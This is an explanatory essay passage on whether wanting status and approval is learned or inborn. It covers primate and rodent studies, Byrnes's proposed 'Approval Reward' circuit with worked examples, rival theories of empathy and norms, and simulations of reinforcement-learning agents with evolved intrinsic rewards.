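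The finding may not hold for the rest of the reward system. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* reports that in the lower striatum of macaques, the cells that respond to rank overlap little with those that respond to a liquid reward. A similar separation could exist in humans without showing up in the scans of praise and money.

Monkeys will give up juice to look at certain other monkeys. *Neuronal Circuits for Social Decision-Making and Their Clinical Implications* describes how Deaner and colleagues offered them a choice between a fixed amount of juice and a varying amount with a picture. If a monkey is equally happy with 10 units of juice alone and 8 units with a picture, the picture is worth 2 units to it. Male monkeys valued pictures of dominant monkeys, and of females' hindquarters, more than pictures of subordinates. This measures how much a monkey values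 looking at a dominant monkey, which may differ from how much it values being dominant, just as some people enjoy reading about celebrities but don't want to be famous.

More recent recordings have examined relative rank. The Transmitter's *Monkeys' amygdala cells adapt to social status* reports that Katalin Gothard's laboratory edited videos of four unfamiliar monkeys to create an invented hierarchy, for example by setting an aggressive monkey beside one smacking its lips in appeasement. Two macaques that watched the videos looked longer at the dominant animals. More than a quarter of the recorded amygdala cells carried information about who an animal was and how far it stood from the other one on the screen. The viewers had no place in this hierarchy. Gothard plans to study monkeys that do, which would come closer to measuring the experience of gaining or losing rank.

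### The need for company

The best evidence for an inborn social reward comes from research on contact, mostly in rodents. Researchers test whether a rodent will press a lever to reach a companion, or whether it prefers a place where it has had company before. Stijovic and colleagues cite work by Matthews and Tye on a homeostatic system for social needs, which keeps contact near a preferred level, much as hunger regulates eating. The hypothalamic neurons found by Dulac's laboratory, which help make isolation unpleasant for mice, would fit such a system. If Keramati and Gutkin's formula for bodily needs also applies to company, an hour with another mouse should be very rewarding to an isolated mouse and little or not at all rewarding to one that has had enough company.

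In people, *Increased frequency of social interaction is associated with enjoyment enhancement* found something like a reward for joining in. When 38 adults played a game of catch, receiving the ball more often increased activity in the right lower striatum, especially in those who did not usually look forward to social contact. The researchers connect this response with a positive self-image, so it may not be a response to company alone.

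All this concerns company and contact, not admiration. Another mouse's touch, smell or warmth could be enough to end a mouse's isolation. Genes can specify detectors for these cues, and none of the cues depends on what the other mouse thinks. A person at a crowded party where everyone looks down on them has company but no regard. A need for company should also be satisfied after a while, whereas many people who already get a great deal of admiration seem to want more, though this is a casual observation, not a measurement.

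### Rank as a token

People and monkeys may not need an inborn drive for status, because rank brings food, mates and safety and so could gain value as a token does. In *Neural systems that facilitate the representation of social rank*, a review covering animals from fish to primates, Dwortz, Curley and colleagues (2022) propose something similar for everyday behaviour. Animals may learn to approach some individuals and avoid others, which could lead them to behave in ways that suit their rank.

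Suppose that the top monkey in a group gets ripe fruit on nine days out of ten, and the bottom monkey on four. The top monkey is attacked on one day in 20 and the bottom monkey on one day in five. If fruit is worth 1 and an attack −2, then an average day is worth

top: 0.9 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.8

bottom: 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0

Ordinary TD learning could therefore make high rank attractive without any detector for rank. This would also explain why people seek status in different ways. A teenager may want to be good at football in one school and at chess in another, depending on which brings friends and invitations.

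A monkey that has always been at the bottom has no stored value for being on top. It could learn that value by climbing one place at a time and finding each step an improvement, or by seeing how others fare, as the macaques did when they learned which object earned apple by watching people exchange it. Either way, it would need to recognise the ranks, and Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that people do this with a fairly elaborate model.

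The benefits of rank may also come much later than the regard, which is the same problem of delay as with the student's praise in December. Small children probably don't face this delay, since a parent's smile often comes seconds before a hug or a treat. Regard could gain value in early childhood, and rank could later gain value from regard.

Likes are harder for the learned-only explanation to account for, because most of them lead to no other reward. If their value were only learned, it should shrink a little each time no other reward followed. The Instagram users in Lindström and colleagues' study posted 418 times on average. If likes lost only 1 per cent of their value with each post, about 1.5 per cent would be left after 418 posts. Yet likes still predicted when people posted next.

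The explanation could still be right. A like from a friend may come before a conversation or an invitation, which would renew its value. The value may also belong to a general idea, such as "people approve of me", that is rewarded elsewhere in life. Lindström and colleagues found that people with more followers got less out of each like, and they suggest habituation as the reason. The stored value of likes may instead have faded, or these people may have had so many likes that each mattered less, as with food after a large meal. Comparing the effect of likes in each user's first hundred and last hundred posts would help a little to separate these possibilities, if the researchers allowed for growth in the number of followers.

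The meme experiment is hard to explain if people value likes only as a means to other rewards, since participants had little to gain from strangers' likes in 25 minutes. It is easier to explain if likes have stored value, which participants could have learned before the experiment. Participants may also have taken the likes as a sign that they were doing the task well, which earlier experiments on goals suggest can be rewarding in itself.

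### Telling the two apart

An inborn reward for regard would respond to other people's good opinion directly, whatever it led to. Byrnes proposes one of this kind, which he calls Approval Reward. The two explanations make different predictions in at least three situations:

| Situation | If status gains value only by learning | If regard is also an inborn reward |
|---|---|---|
| People admire someone, but it never brings anything else | The appeal fades with experience | The appeal lasts as long as the admiration |
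| A secret rank brings food or money, but nobody else knows of it | It becomes attractive in the same way as a public one | It is less attractive than a public one |
| Animals grow up where rank has never affected food, mates or safety | They make little effort to gain rank | They still compete for it |

Researchers could test the first two in adults. They could give players of an online game a private score that buys vouchers and a public score that brings only compliments, and measure over several months how hard the players work for each. But if the public score kept its appeal, a defender of the learned-only view could reply that compliments still bring benefits outside the game. If it lost its appeal, a defender of the inborn view could say that the compliments had come to seem insincere.

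Young animals would make a cleaner test because an experimenter can control everything that rank has ever brought them. The experimenter could raise macaques in a group where each has a feeder that only it can open, and where clear screens let them see each other's gestures but prevent attacks. They would all have the same amount of contact, so rank could not bring extra company either. When they are older, they would get two levers, one that shows a live companion smacking its lips at them in appeasement and one that shows the same companion doing nothing. On the learned-only explanation, the monkeys should have no lasting preference for the first lever, because appeasement has never led to anything. If they kept preferring it, the gesture would seem to be rewarding in itself.

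Raising monkeys this way would be slow, expensive and ethically doubtful, since it would deprive them of a normal social life. It might also damage any inborn social drives, so a lack of interest in the lever would be hard to interpret. A subordinate that smacks its lips may only be afraid, so a monkey that likes to see others give way may want something simpler than admiration.

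## Approval Reward: a proposed inborn circuit for wanting to be admired

An inborn reward for being admired would have to respond to what someone else feels, and no sense organ detects admiration. The idea that a colleague thinks well of you forms in the cortex during life, so genes can't specify it directly, just as they can't specify the idea of a spider. Byrnes had puzzled over this problem since 2019. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he proposed a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that would detect other people's feelings through one's own. In November 2025 he worked out what the circuit would mean for everyday life.

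### A friend looks up and smiles

Suppose Anna walks into a café and her friend Ben looks up, meets her eye and smiles. Inborn detectors in Anna's brainstem respond to his face and, Byrnes thinks, to the eye contact. They switch on the signal for another person's presence, which Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). They also pull Anna's attention towards Ben, so her cortex is occupied with him.

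The flag then draws Anna's attention away from her own heartbeat, warmth and muscle tension for a fraction of a second. Normally, the parts of her cortex that represent bodily feelings have to match the signals coming from her body. Without that constraint, they settle into whatever pattern fits best with the rest of her thoughts, which are about Ben. Anna learned long ago that smiling goes with feeling good, so the pattern for feeling good becomes active.

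A short-term predictor, the kind of circuit that makes the man in the cellar tense up at the word "spider", has learned from Anna's own past that this pattern goes with pleasure. The Steering Subsystem cannot interpret the cortex's unlabelled patterns without the predictor, which turns this one into a signal it can use. When the predictor signals pleasure while the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the pleasure as Ben's.

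For this to work, the predictor must take its input from the cortex's models of bodily feeling, and it must learn only while Anna is attending to her own body. In Byrnes's example of a tyrannical boss, one predictor of tension gets visual input and learns that the sight of the boss usually makes the employee tense. Another gets input about bodily feelings and becomes active when the boss herself seems tense. The Steering Subsystem can therefore receive separate signals for how a situation feels to the employee and how the boss seems to feel.

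Two more variables determine whether Ben's apparent pleasure rewards Anna, and how strongly. The first is a "friend (+) vs enemy (–)" parameter, which sets whether his pleasure feels good or bad to her. Byrnes suspects that this parameter moves towards "friend" partly when good things happen to Anna around that person, such as being brought food when she is hungry. The second is a quick jump in physiological arousal, the body's state of alertness, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Anna's neighbour and her boss may both count as friends, but her boss's mood has a stronger effect on her.

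Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram, which comes to roughly this:

reward = flag × arousal × friend × feeling

The flag is 1 or 0, and the friend setting and the other person's feeling can each be positive or negative. With made-up numbers, the circuit gives:

| What Anna notices | Arousal | Friend | Feeling | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben smiles at her | 0.8 | +1 | +1 | +0.8 |
| Ben frowns at her | 0.8 | +1 | −1 | −0.8 |
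| A rival smiles at her | 0.8 | −1 | +1 | −0.8 |
| A rival scowls at her | 0.8 | −1 | −1 | +0.8 |
| Ben laughs with someone across the room | 0.1 | +1 | +1 | +0.1 |

Anna doesn't have to take Ben's point of view for this process to work, and it may be over before she could notice it. It also works only for feelings. If Anna works out that Ben is looking at a saxophone, the Steering Subsystem can't respond, because it has no inborn signal for saxophones. Byrnes concludes that social instincts can respond to what other people seem to feel, but not directly to what they see or think. That makes admiration harder to explain, because admiring someone partly means having a thought about them.

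### From Ben's pleasure to Ben's approval

As described so far, the circuit rewards Anna whenever Ben seems happy, whatever the reason. Byrnes thinks the same circuit, unchanged, also produces a wish to be liked, because it responds most strongly when Ben is attending to Anna. Eye contact is the clearest case, but Ben turning to face her has a similar effect, even if he is wearing sunglasses, and so does Ben walking up and saying "hey". Detectors for being noticed are probably very old, since a mouse should stop hiding and run when a fox turns towards it.

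Suppose Anna sees Ben pleased ten times in a week. Four times he is looking at her, and her arousal is 0.8. The other six times he is busy with something else, and her arousal is 0.1. She gets 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 units of reward when he is looking at her and 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 when he isn't. About 84 per cent of the reward arrives while she is thinking something like "Ben is pleased, and he's looking at me". Byrnes's rule gives credit to the active thought, so she mostly learns to want Ben to be pleased and looking at her.

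The step from "pleased while looking at me" to "pleased with me" depends on people's expressions being mostly about the person they are looking at, but often they aren't. Ben may be smiling about a football result. Byrnes accepts a version of this. He thinks giving a friend good news is rewarding because the friend is happy at that moment, and that any rise in the friend's opinion of you is incidental. He also describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat a video game and beams afterwards, although the adult has said he doesn't care. Byrnes attributes this to the boy assuming that the adult feels what the boy himself would feel.

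*Social drives 1*, the first of the November 2025 posts, sorts the circuit's rewards by whether the other person counts as a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to feel good about you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

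Approval Reward is Byrnes's name for a group of situations in which the circuit fires, not for a separate circuit. He finds it elegant that one circuit could cover so much, but says there was no particular reason to expect this and there could have been two, three or seven circuits.

### Status, norms and pride

Byrnes used to think that a person's approval was rewarding in proportion to how much you admired them. He now thinks it depends on how much seems to be at stake when you deal with them. His nine-year-old son constantly tries to impress his parents, but barely cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him. If a compliment from the four-year-old produces an arousal of 0.1 and the same compliment from a parent produces 0.8, the parent's is eight times as rewarding. If Byrnes is right, people will seek the good opinion of those who can affect their lives, which is close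 to what most people mean by seeking status. They will also want credit and avoid blame. Powerful people will tend to collect flatterers, because they enjoy flattery and because everyone around them feels a strong pull to please them.

Approval Reward covers only status that comes from being liked. For status that comes from being feared, Byrnes suggests a parallel circuit that detects when another person seems to feel fear or submission. In the lever test proposed for young macaques, that circuit could make a monkey work to see a companion's appeasing gestures even if the monkey had no wish to be admired.

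People learn norms from approval in much the same way. If a teenager's older friends like baggy jeans, their faces show it when she wears a pair, and the reward attaches to the thought of wearing baggy jeans. Byrnes notes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, which fits a reward that depends on who matters to you. He once thought that norms also spread in a second way, in which liking a person makes whatever they do seem good. He withdrew this idea in 2025 because a fan who takes up skateboarding would soon learn that skateboarding alone doesn't bring the pleasure of seeing her idol skateboard.

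Byrnes extends the account to rebels, who he thinks are usually following the norms of some other group, perhaps characters in films. He may often be right, but if anyone's approval can count, including that of fictional people, the theory can explain almost any taste after the fact.

Pride requires a reward that thinking alone can trigger, just as the thought of an unseen spider can trigger fear. *Social drives 1* argues that brains work this way because otherwise a person could feel better about a spider by closing their eyes. In the same way, Anna can be rewarded by imagining Ben's approval when he isn't there.

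The imagined reward is much weaker than the real one, but it is available at any time. Byrnes guesses that some people think about how they look to others as many as 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He noticed the habit in himself when he realised that a compliment on one of his essays always made him want to reread it because he was picturing the other person enjoying each paragraph. He thinks this habit also shapes which desires people regard as their own. Someone whose friends admire solitary walks and sneer at reading may say they really want to walk and call reading in bed a bad habit, although both appeal to them.

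The persistence of pride doesn't favour either Byrnes's account or the learned-only view. If imagined approval had only stored value, that value should fade. Suppose it fell by 0.01 per cent with each imagining that led to nothing. About 37 per cent would be left after a day of 10,000 imaginings, and less than 0.1 per cent after a week. In Byrnes's account, the value lasts because the predictors learn little or nothing during imagination. But the same rule could also protect a stored value under the learned-only view.

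Imagined onlookers also weaken a test from the previous section. If other people's regard is an inborn reward, a secret rank should be less attractive than a public one, but a person with a secret rank can imagine being found out and admired. The difference in appeal should therefore be smaller than the simple version of the theory implies, and it might be hard to detect in people who daydream a lot.

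### Byrnes's case that the reward is inborn

Wanting to be liked seems to occur in every culture, but Byrnes accepts that people everywhere could learn it from similar experiences. His earlier essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, gives his reasons for favouring an inborn drive. Children seek admiration early and reliably. Adults differ in how much they care about it, and most can't stop caring even when it brings them nothing. He adds that some sociopaths, who he thinks rely on learned strategies in social life, readily seek pity to get favours. Most people avoid this because being pitied is unpleasant, which suggests to him that their wish for admiration isn't just a strategy.

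None of this is strong evidence. An early start fits the learned account too, since parents smile at babies and feed them from the first day. He calls his point about sociopaths an impression, and sociopaths differ from other people in many ways.

Byrnes's more theoretical argument is that people want a thing only if it regularly comes within a second or so before a primary reward, or if they are consciously pursuing something else through it. People who enjoy a compliment aren't thinking about its long-term benefits, so the compliment must itself lead to an immediate primary reward. The argument depends on this rule, which may have exceptions. Rats worked, at least for a while, for a second-order cue that had only ever come before another cue, and recall or replay might attach value to a compliment long after it was given. Byrnes could answer that value gained in these ways fades unless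 primary reward keeps renewing it, but nobody has measured whether the value of approval does.

Byrnes is less sure of this circuit than of the inborn detectors and short-term predictors that feed it. He feels "pretty good" about the brief drop in bodily attention, but he describes the particular social instincts he builds from these parts, including the friend-or-enemy circuit, as much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". In May 2026 he wrote that he was more confident than ever that an inborn drive lies behind the wish to be liked. But in June 2026 he added a notice to *Valence & Liking / Admiring* advising people not to bother reading it, because there was "very little of this post left that seems worth reading". His confidence in the drive has grown while his account of how it works has changed almost completely, which is a reason to trust the general idea more than any one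 diagram.

### Results that would count against it

The most direct test of the theory is to look for the neurons it predicts. Byrnes guesses that the person flag is in one of the small cell groups of the medial preoptic hypothalamus, many of which take part in social behaviour. He expects the friend-or-enemy setting to consist of two groups that suppress each other, as the neurons for hunger and fullness do. To his knowledge, nobody has identified these groups yet, and he thinks they are probably among the hundreds of small groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied. He suggests finding an inborn detector for other animals, tracing where its output goes and testing each destination in turn. If researchers mapped all the connections and found no cell group that combined signals from such detectors with predictions of pleasure, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

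The evidence from rodents is less decisive. Byrnes cites studies in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and freed trapped rats only if they felt friendly towards them. He points out that a simpler mechanism could explain this. Rats may squeak in a particular way when they are happy, and hearing that squeak may be a primary reward for other rats, without their reading the squeaker's feelings.

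The brief drop in bodily attention would be hard for people to notice and report, but an experiment should be able to measure it. An experimenter could apply faint pulses of warmth to participants' skin while faces on a screen turned towards or away from them. Byrnes's account predicts that participants will miss more pulses just after a face turns towards them. Any startling event might distract them, so the experiment would also need an equally startling event that didn't involve a person. If participants missed just as many pulses after that event, the experiment would give no evidence that other people have a special effect.

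Reducing eye contact would be a weak test of the theory. Byrnes thinks that meeting someone's eyes raises arousal and so magnifies their approval or disapproval, which could explain why embarrassed people look away or cover their faces. Praise from someone who is looking at you should therefore be more rewarding than the same words from someone looking at a phone. The learned account predicts this too, because people who look at you usually mean what they say. And if praise worked just as well over the telephone or from someone wearing sunglasses, Byrnes could attribute the effect to the voice and the direction of the face. The theory more firmly predicts that people who receive little direct attention of any kind while growing up will care less about being liked, relative to how much they care about others' happiness, but such a childhood would also affect them in many other ways.

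Differences between people offer more. Since one circuit produces both compassion and the wish to be liked, the two might be expected to rise and fall together, and Byrnes's impression is that they don't. He explains this by what sets the circuit off. The earlier example can be rerun for people with different patterns of arousal:

| Person | Reward while the friend is busy elsewhere | Reward while the friend is looking at them | Share that teaches a wish to be liked |
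|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 | 84% |
| Someone roused almost only by direct attention | 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 | 96% |
| Someone easily roused who avoids eye contact | 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 21% |

Byrnes thinks the third pattern is common in autism, where eye contact can be overwhelming. He thinks this explains why many autistic people care relatively little about being admired but feel compassion much as others do. He also predicts that extraverts and thrill-seekers, whose arousal he takes to be low, will tend to want status more than they feel compassion. He hasn't checked this prediction and doesn't hold it strongly. His theory of sociopathy is that in people with extremely low arousal, every reward from the circuit is weak while hunger stays normal.

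Byrnes has so many plausible explanations for each case that together they could explain away nearly any result. One reader told him that she was highly sensitive to other people's opinions of her but felt almost no concern when people she loved were distressed. He suggested that she might feel concern without noticing it, or might have learned long ago to avoid a feeling that was too painful. *Social drives 1* also lists five reasons the circuit might not respond when a friend is suffering. The observer may not be thinking about the friend, may not see them as a person, may see them as an enemy or as unimportant, or may believe they are fine.

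Measuring arousal first would remove some of this freedom. Researchers could record how much more each person's pupils widen when someone looks at them than when someone is merely nearby, and use that difference to predict which people care more about being liked than about others' happiness. Pupils follow changes in arousal over about a second, which is fast enough for most encounters. If a large study found no relationship, that result would be hard to explain away.

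### Who would punish first

One reader accepted that Approval Reward explains why people follow norms but doubted that it could explain why they began to enforce them. In a group where everyone values honesty but nobody has ever scolded a liar, nobody would start, because the first person to do it would have no reason to expect admiration from others who haven't learned that people who scold liars care about honesty.

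Byrnes answered that people first come into conflict for reasons unrelated to approval. In his example, one sister wants pizza, the other wants sushi, and their parents will choose only one. Each is making the other's evening worse, so each starts to see the other as more of an "enemy", and they get angry and punish each other. Anyone who watches such quarrels learns that people get angry about things they think are bad. People can then use anger to show what they value, for example by getting angry at a liar to impress a friend who prizes honesty.

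The reader found this plausible, if Byrnes can explain how the friend-or-enemy setting changes, which he hasn't yet worked out. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposes a different first step that doesn't need this setting. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024), she argues that people and other animals generally like what is familiar and find the unexpected unpleasant. Someone who sees unusual behaviour feels bad and is therefore less friendly to whoever is doing it, which punishes the behaviour unintentionally. She cites an experiment in which children aged 4 to 13 learned that members of a group usually listened to one kind of music, and then disapproved of a member who listened to another.

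Heyes also reviews evidence on why people go on punishing. In laboratory games, people often pay to punish a player who has cheated somebody else. In more natural settings, people in Western countries seldom do this when nobody is watching, and she suggests that players in the games may want to impress the experimenters. This fits Byrnes's claim that approval keeps enforcement going better than it fits an inborn desire to see rules upheld. It may also be a minor problem for his idea that people imagine onlookers, whose approval should lead to some punishing even in private.

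### Status, or something that overlaps it

Another critic questioned whether people's desire for status could rest on physical cues such as how long others look at them, since people also care about their reputation on internet forums, where they never see each other's faces. Byrnes replied that the cues are needed only at the start. Face-to-face encounters train the predictors, which then respond to similar situations, including written ones. The method works because the idea of another person's happiness overlaps with the idea of one's own. He doesn't think genes could use it to make people want arbitrary things, such as leaving many descendants.

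Whether the result should be called a desire for status is less clear. A person could satisfy Approval Reward with flattery from digital companions, or by misreading polite boredom as interest, while their standing among other people fell. Byrnes grants that Approval Reward can diverge from status in this way, but he wonders whether the question is well defined, since people may have formed their concept of status by looking at what they already wanted.

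For explaining admiration, the difference matters mainly when a person's rank doesn't match how others seem to feel about them. If people want rank itself, learning that their admirers were insincere should spoil the pleasure, because they never had the rank they thought they had. Approval Reward also predicts this, because once people believe their admirers were insincere, the admirers no longer seem pleased with them. But it predicts that some of the pleasure will return whenever an admirer smiles at them convincingly, much as an illusion still looks real to someone who knows it is one.

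### Accounts without a dedicated circuit

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* proposes that people learn to value approval for its own sake, without any genes for it. A baby's comfort depends closely on its caregivers' moods, because contented caregivers bring food, warmth and touch, while angry ones bring loud, frightening noise. Through ordinary learning, the child picks up these links early and comes to judge things by how caregivers react to them, just as it judges chocolate and flames by how they feel.

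The paper also explains why such a reward would be useful. A farmer whose crop fails can't easily tell whether the seed, the soil, the weather or the sowing was to blame, and finds out a year late. An experienced neighbour can frown at a mistake during the sowing. Approval shortens the delays that make credit assignment so hard, and disapproval can teach a child to avoid a poisonous mushroom, and does much less harm than eating one. But this advantage would favour an inborn reward for approval as much as a learned one, and the paper presents its argument as compatible with both.

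Heyes argues mainly against the theory that people inherit mental machinery specialised for learning and enforcing rules. She thinks people learn to do this mostly through general learning processes and acquire the rest from their culture as children. For example, a Victorian child who got smiles for standing up when adults came in would eventually enjoy standing up for its own sake. Byrnes's circuit contains no rules, so this criticism largely doesn't apply to it. Heyes also allows for a small genetic "starter kit" that includes a bias towards faces and voices and a greater sensitivity to social rewards than other primates have. Byrnes could say that he is trying to explain where that sensitivity comes from, though his circuit probably has more parts than Heyes would want in the kit.

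Her standard of evidence is a bigger problem for Byrnes. She argues that a trait's universality or early appearance suggests inheritance only if children lacked the information to learn it. Byrnes's case for an inborn drive relies partly on universality and early appearance, but babies have plenty of opportunity to learn that happy adults are good to have around.

Beren Millidge, lead author of the *Reward Bases* model, argued in 2023 that the ability to share feelings needs no special instinct. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, he starts from the fact that the brain learns to predict its own rewards. The idea of a friend eating chocolate resembles the idea of eating it yourself, so a predictor trained on your own pleasure will also respond to your friend's. Evolution could then strengthen or redirect this response.

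Byrnes objects in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to treat similar things differently, as when someone likes feta but dislikes tofu. The learning rule from the cellar example shows the problem. Suppose the prediction adds a weight for "eating chocolate" to a weight for who is eating, all weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. You eat chocolate, which is worth 1, then watch a friend eat some, which is worth 0 to you, and keep alternating.

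| Round | Prediction when you eat | Prediction when your friend eats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

By the third round the shared pleasure has almost gone, because each time your friend ate, the predictor was wrong and learning corrected the error. In Byrnes's circuit, one's own feelings transfer to another person's much as they do in Millidge's account, but the transfer survives because the predictor stops learning while attention is off the body. The comment *I expected quite different argument for empathy* takes a position between them, in which the potential for empathy arises without a dedicated mechanism but further learning would separate one's own feelings from the other person's. The remaining disagreement is about what prevents this separation, and whether it needed to evolve for that purpose.

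Feelings toward enemies are also hard to explain if empathy is the default. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* argues that people model others' emotions with the same circuits they use to read their own, so they feel for anyone they see as similar to themselves. That could explain indifference to a person who seems alien, but not pleasure at a rival's bad luck, which requires something to reverse the sign of the feeling, as Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting does.

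These rival accounts are all compatible with Byrnes's route from sharing people's pleasure to wanting their approval. If shared feelings are strongest when the other person is looking at you, the brain will credit the reward mainly to being liked, whether the sharing is inborn or a by-product of learning. The accounts differ on how long the effect of shared feelings should last. If nothing protects these feelings from being unlearned, a friend's smiles should lose their effect after enough of them have brought no other reward. In Byrnes's account, the smiles should keep their effect as long as the friend still counts as a friend and still raises arousal. People become less sensitive to feelings they see every day, but falling arousal could cause that, so a study would have to compare people whose arousal, measured by how much their pupils widen, had not fallen since the beginning.

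## Simulated agents whose reward functions were evolved or built in

Children could learn to want to be liked if being liked reliably brings help and safety, so it is not obvious why evolution would build a circuit like the one Byrnes proposes. Researchers cannot rerun evolution on animals, but they can give simulated agents different inborn rewards, let each agent learn for a lifetime, and see which rewards leave agents best off.

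*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) sets out a framework for such simulations. It distinguishes *fitness*, the researcher's measure of the agent's success, from *reward*, the signal the agent learns from. Fitness might be the number of meals an agent eats in its lifetime, used as a substitute for its number of offspring. The agent tries only to get reward, and evolution favours reward functions that lead to high fitness.

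### When to leave a want to learning

In the example of the student, her decision to study gained no value under stepwise TD learning until the fifth praise. This delay matters little to an animal that has 1,000 such successes in its life, but an animal that has only ten goes through four of them before the early step gains any value. An inborn reward for the early step would remove this delay.

An inborn reward can also mislead. Suppose a liking for opening boxes saves an animal four meals if boxes hold food where it lives, and costs it 20 meals in wasted effort if they don't. If q is the share of animals born where boxes are empty, the liking helps on average when

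4 × (1 − q) > 20 × q

which means when q is below one in six. Above that, evolution does better to leave boxes to learning. These numbers are made up, but they show why both the length of life and the reliability of the environment matter.

### Rewarding an agent for opening a box

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, extended the framework and tested it in two small worlds. One was a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. The boxes stayed in the same corners throughout an agent's life, but the corners differed between agents. To eat, an agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, while the box was half open, before the food escaped. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. An agent's fitness was the number of meals it ate.

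Each agent began with almost blank value estimates and learned by Q-learning. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each a list of seven numbers, one for every possible combination of the state of the boxes and whether the agent had just eaten. Some lists rewarded only eating and gave every hungry step the same small penalty. Others could also reward an agent for what it did to the boxes, but none could reward it for being in a particular place.

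In one condition, the boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The search found these rewards:

| Situation | Food throughout, best reward | Food throughout, best reward for eating alone | Food in second half, best reward | Food in second half, best reward for eating alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
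| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

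In both conditions, the best reward function favoured a half-open box, although opening a box does not itself feed the agent. When food was there from the start, opening a box earned 0.1 or 0.2. When food came late, opening a box earned −0.01, and any other step taken while hungry earned −0.05.

This small difference matters most while the boxes are empty. An agent rewarded only for eating gets −0.01 at every step of its youth, whatever it does. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, the value of every action approaches −0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = −1, so the agent learns no preference for the boxes over an empty corner. Under the best reward function, the extra 0.04 also raises the value of the steps that lead to a box. Ten steps away, it adds 0.04 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.036. When food appears, the agent has already learned how to reach the boxes and open them.

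Agents with the best reward function ate more in both conditions. They ran back and forth between the boxes, because the trip usually took less time than an open box took to close. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box. Some other reward functions led agents to open boxes even more often, but those agents often didn't stop to eat.

The search included reward functions that rewarded only eating, so the best function it found had to do at least as well as the best of those. The informative result is that this function also rewarded opening boxes, because every agent needed to open them. The location of the boxes differed from life to life, and each agent learned it by experience.

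### Making up for a poor planner

The other world had three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. The agent could not see the worm until it reached its square. After each meal, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors.

This agent was model-based, but its world model had no memory of which corridors the agent had just checked. It therefore kept predicting food in places where the agent had once found some. The candidate reward functions had the form

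reward = a × (1 after eating, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The second part is 0 for an action the agent has just repeated and close to 1 for one it hasn't tried for a long time.

| Reward | a | b | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
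| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating worms got stuck and ate far fewer of them than an agent moving at random. The best reward function gave 0.989 × 0.9, or about 0.89, for repeating an action after ten steps, which is six times the reward for having eaten. The researchers had guessed that a reward for novelty would help and put it into the formula themselves, so the search only found how heavily to weight it.

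A temporary bonus, like the early pleasure in Dayan's proposal, would not have solved this problem. Singh and colleagues point out that such a bonus can speed up learning but can't help an agent whose best plan under its faulty model is to stay stuck. In the world of boxes, the bonus might also have worn off before the food arrived.

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels argued that a creature that understood the world perfectly would do best to want only descendants. They argued that people lack that understanding, and so leave more descendants if they want intermediate things such as food and sex.

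Singh and colleagues think animals' curiosity is inborn for similar reasons. Children explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to link exploring with food, and the opportunity to explore keeps its appeal without further pairing with other rewards. Byrnes argues similarly that the wish to be liked is inborn. The case for curiosity is stronger, because experimenters have tested whether its appeal lasts and nobody has done the same for approval.

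### What a reward can carry from one life to the next

Simulated natural selection can also find reward functions. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes an early simulation in which each organism had an inherited network that evaluated its situation and another that chose its actions. Learning adjusted the second network according to the evaluations of the first. Populations that both learned and evolved were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations that did only one.

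Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, tested how much knowledge a reward function could hold. Their reward function was a neural network that took in everything the agent had done and encountered so far in its life. They adjusted this network over many lifetimes to raise the agents' total score. Every new agent started with random behaviour, so only the reward function carried knowledge from one lifetime to the next.

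In one world, an agent had to pick up a key before it could open any of three boxes. The key scored nothing, and the value of the boxes changed from one lifetime to the next. Agents that learned from the score alone never learned to open a box, while agents with the learned reward function came close to the best possible behaviour. Like money, the key was useful only for what it gave access to, but it opened the boxes in every lifetime, so the reward function could store that fact.

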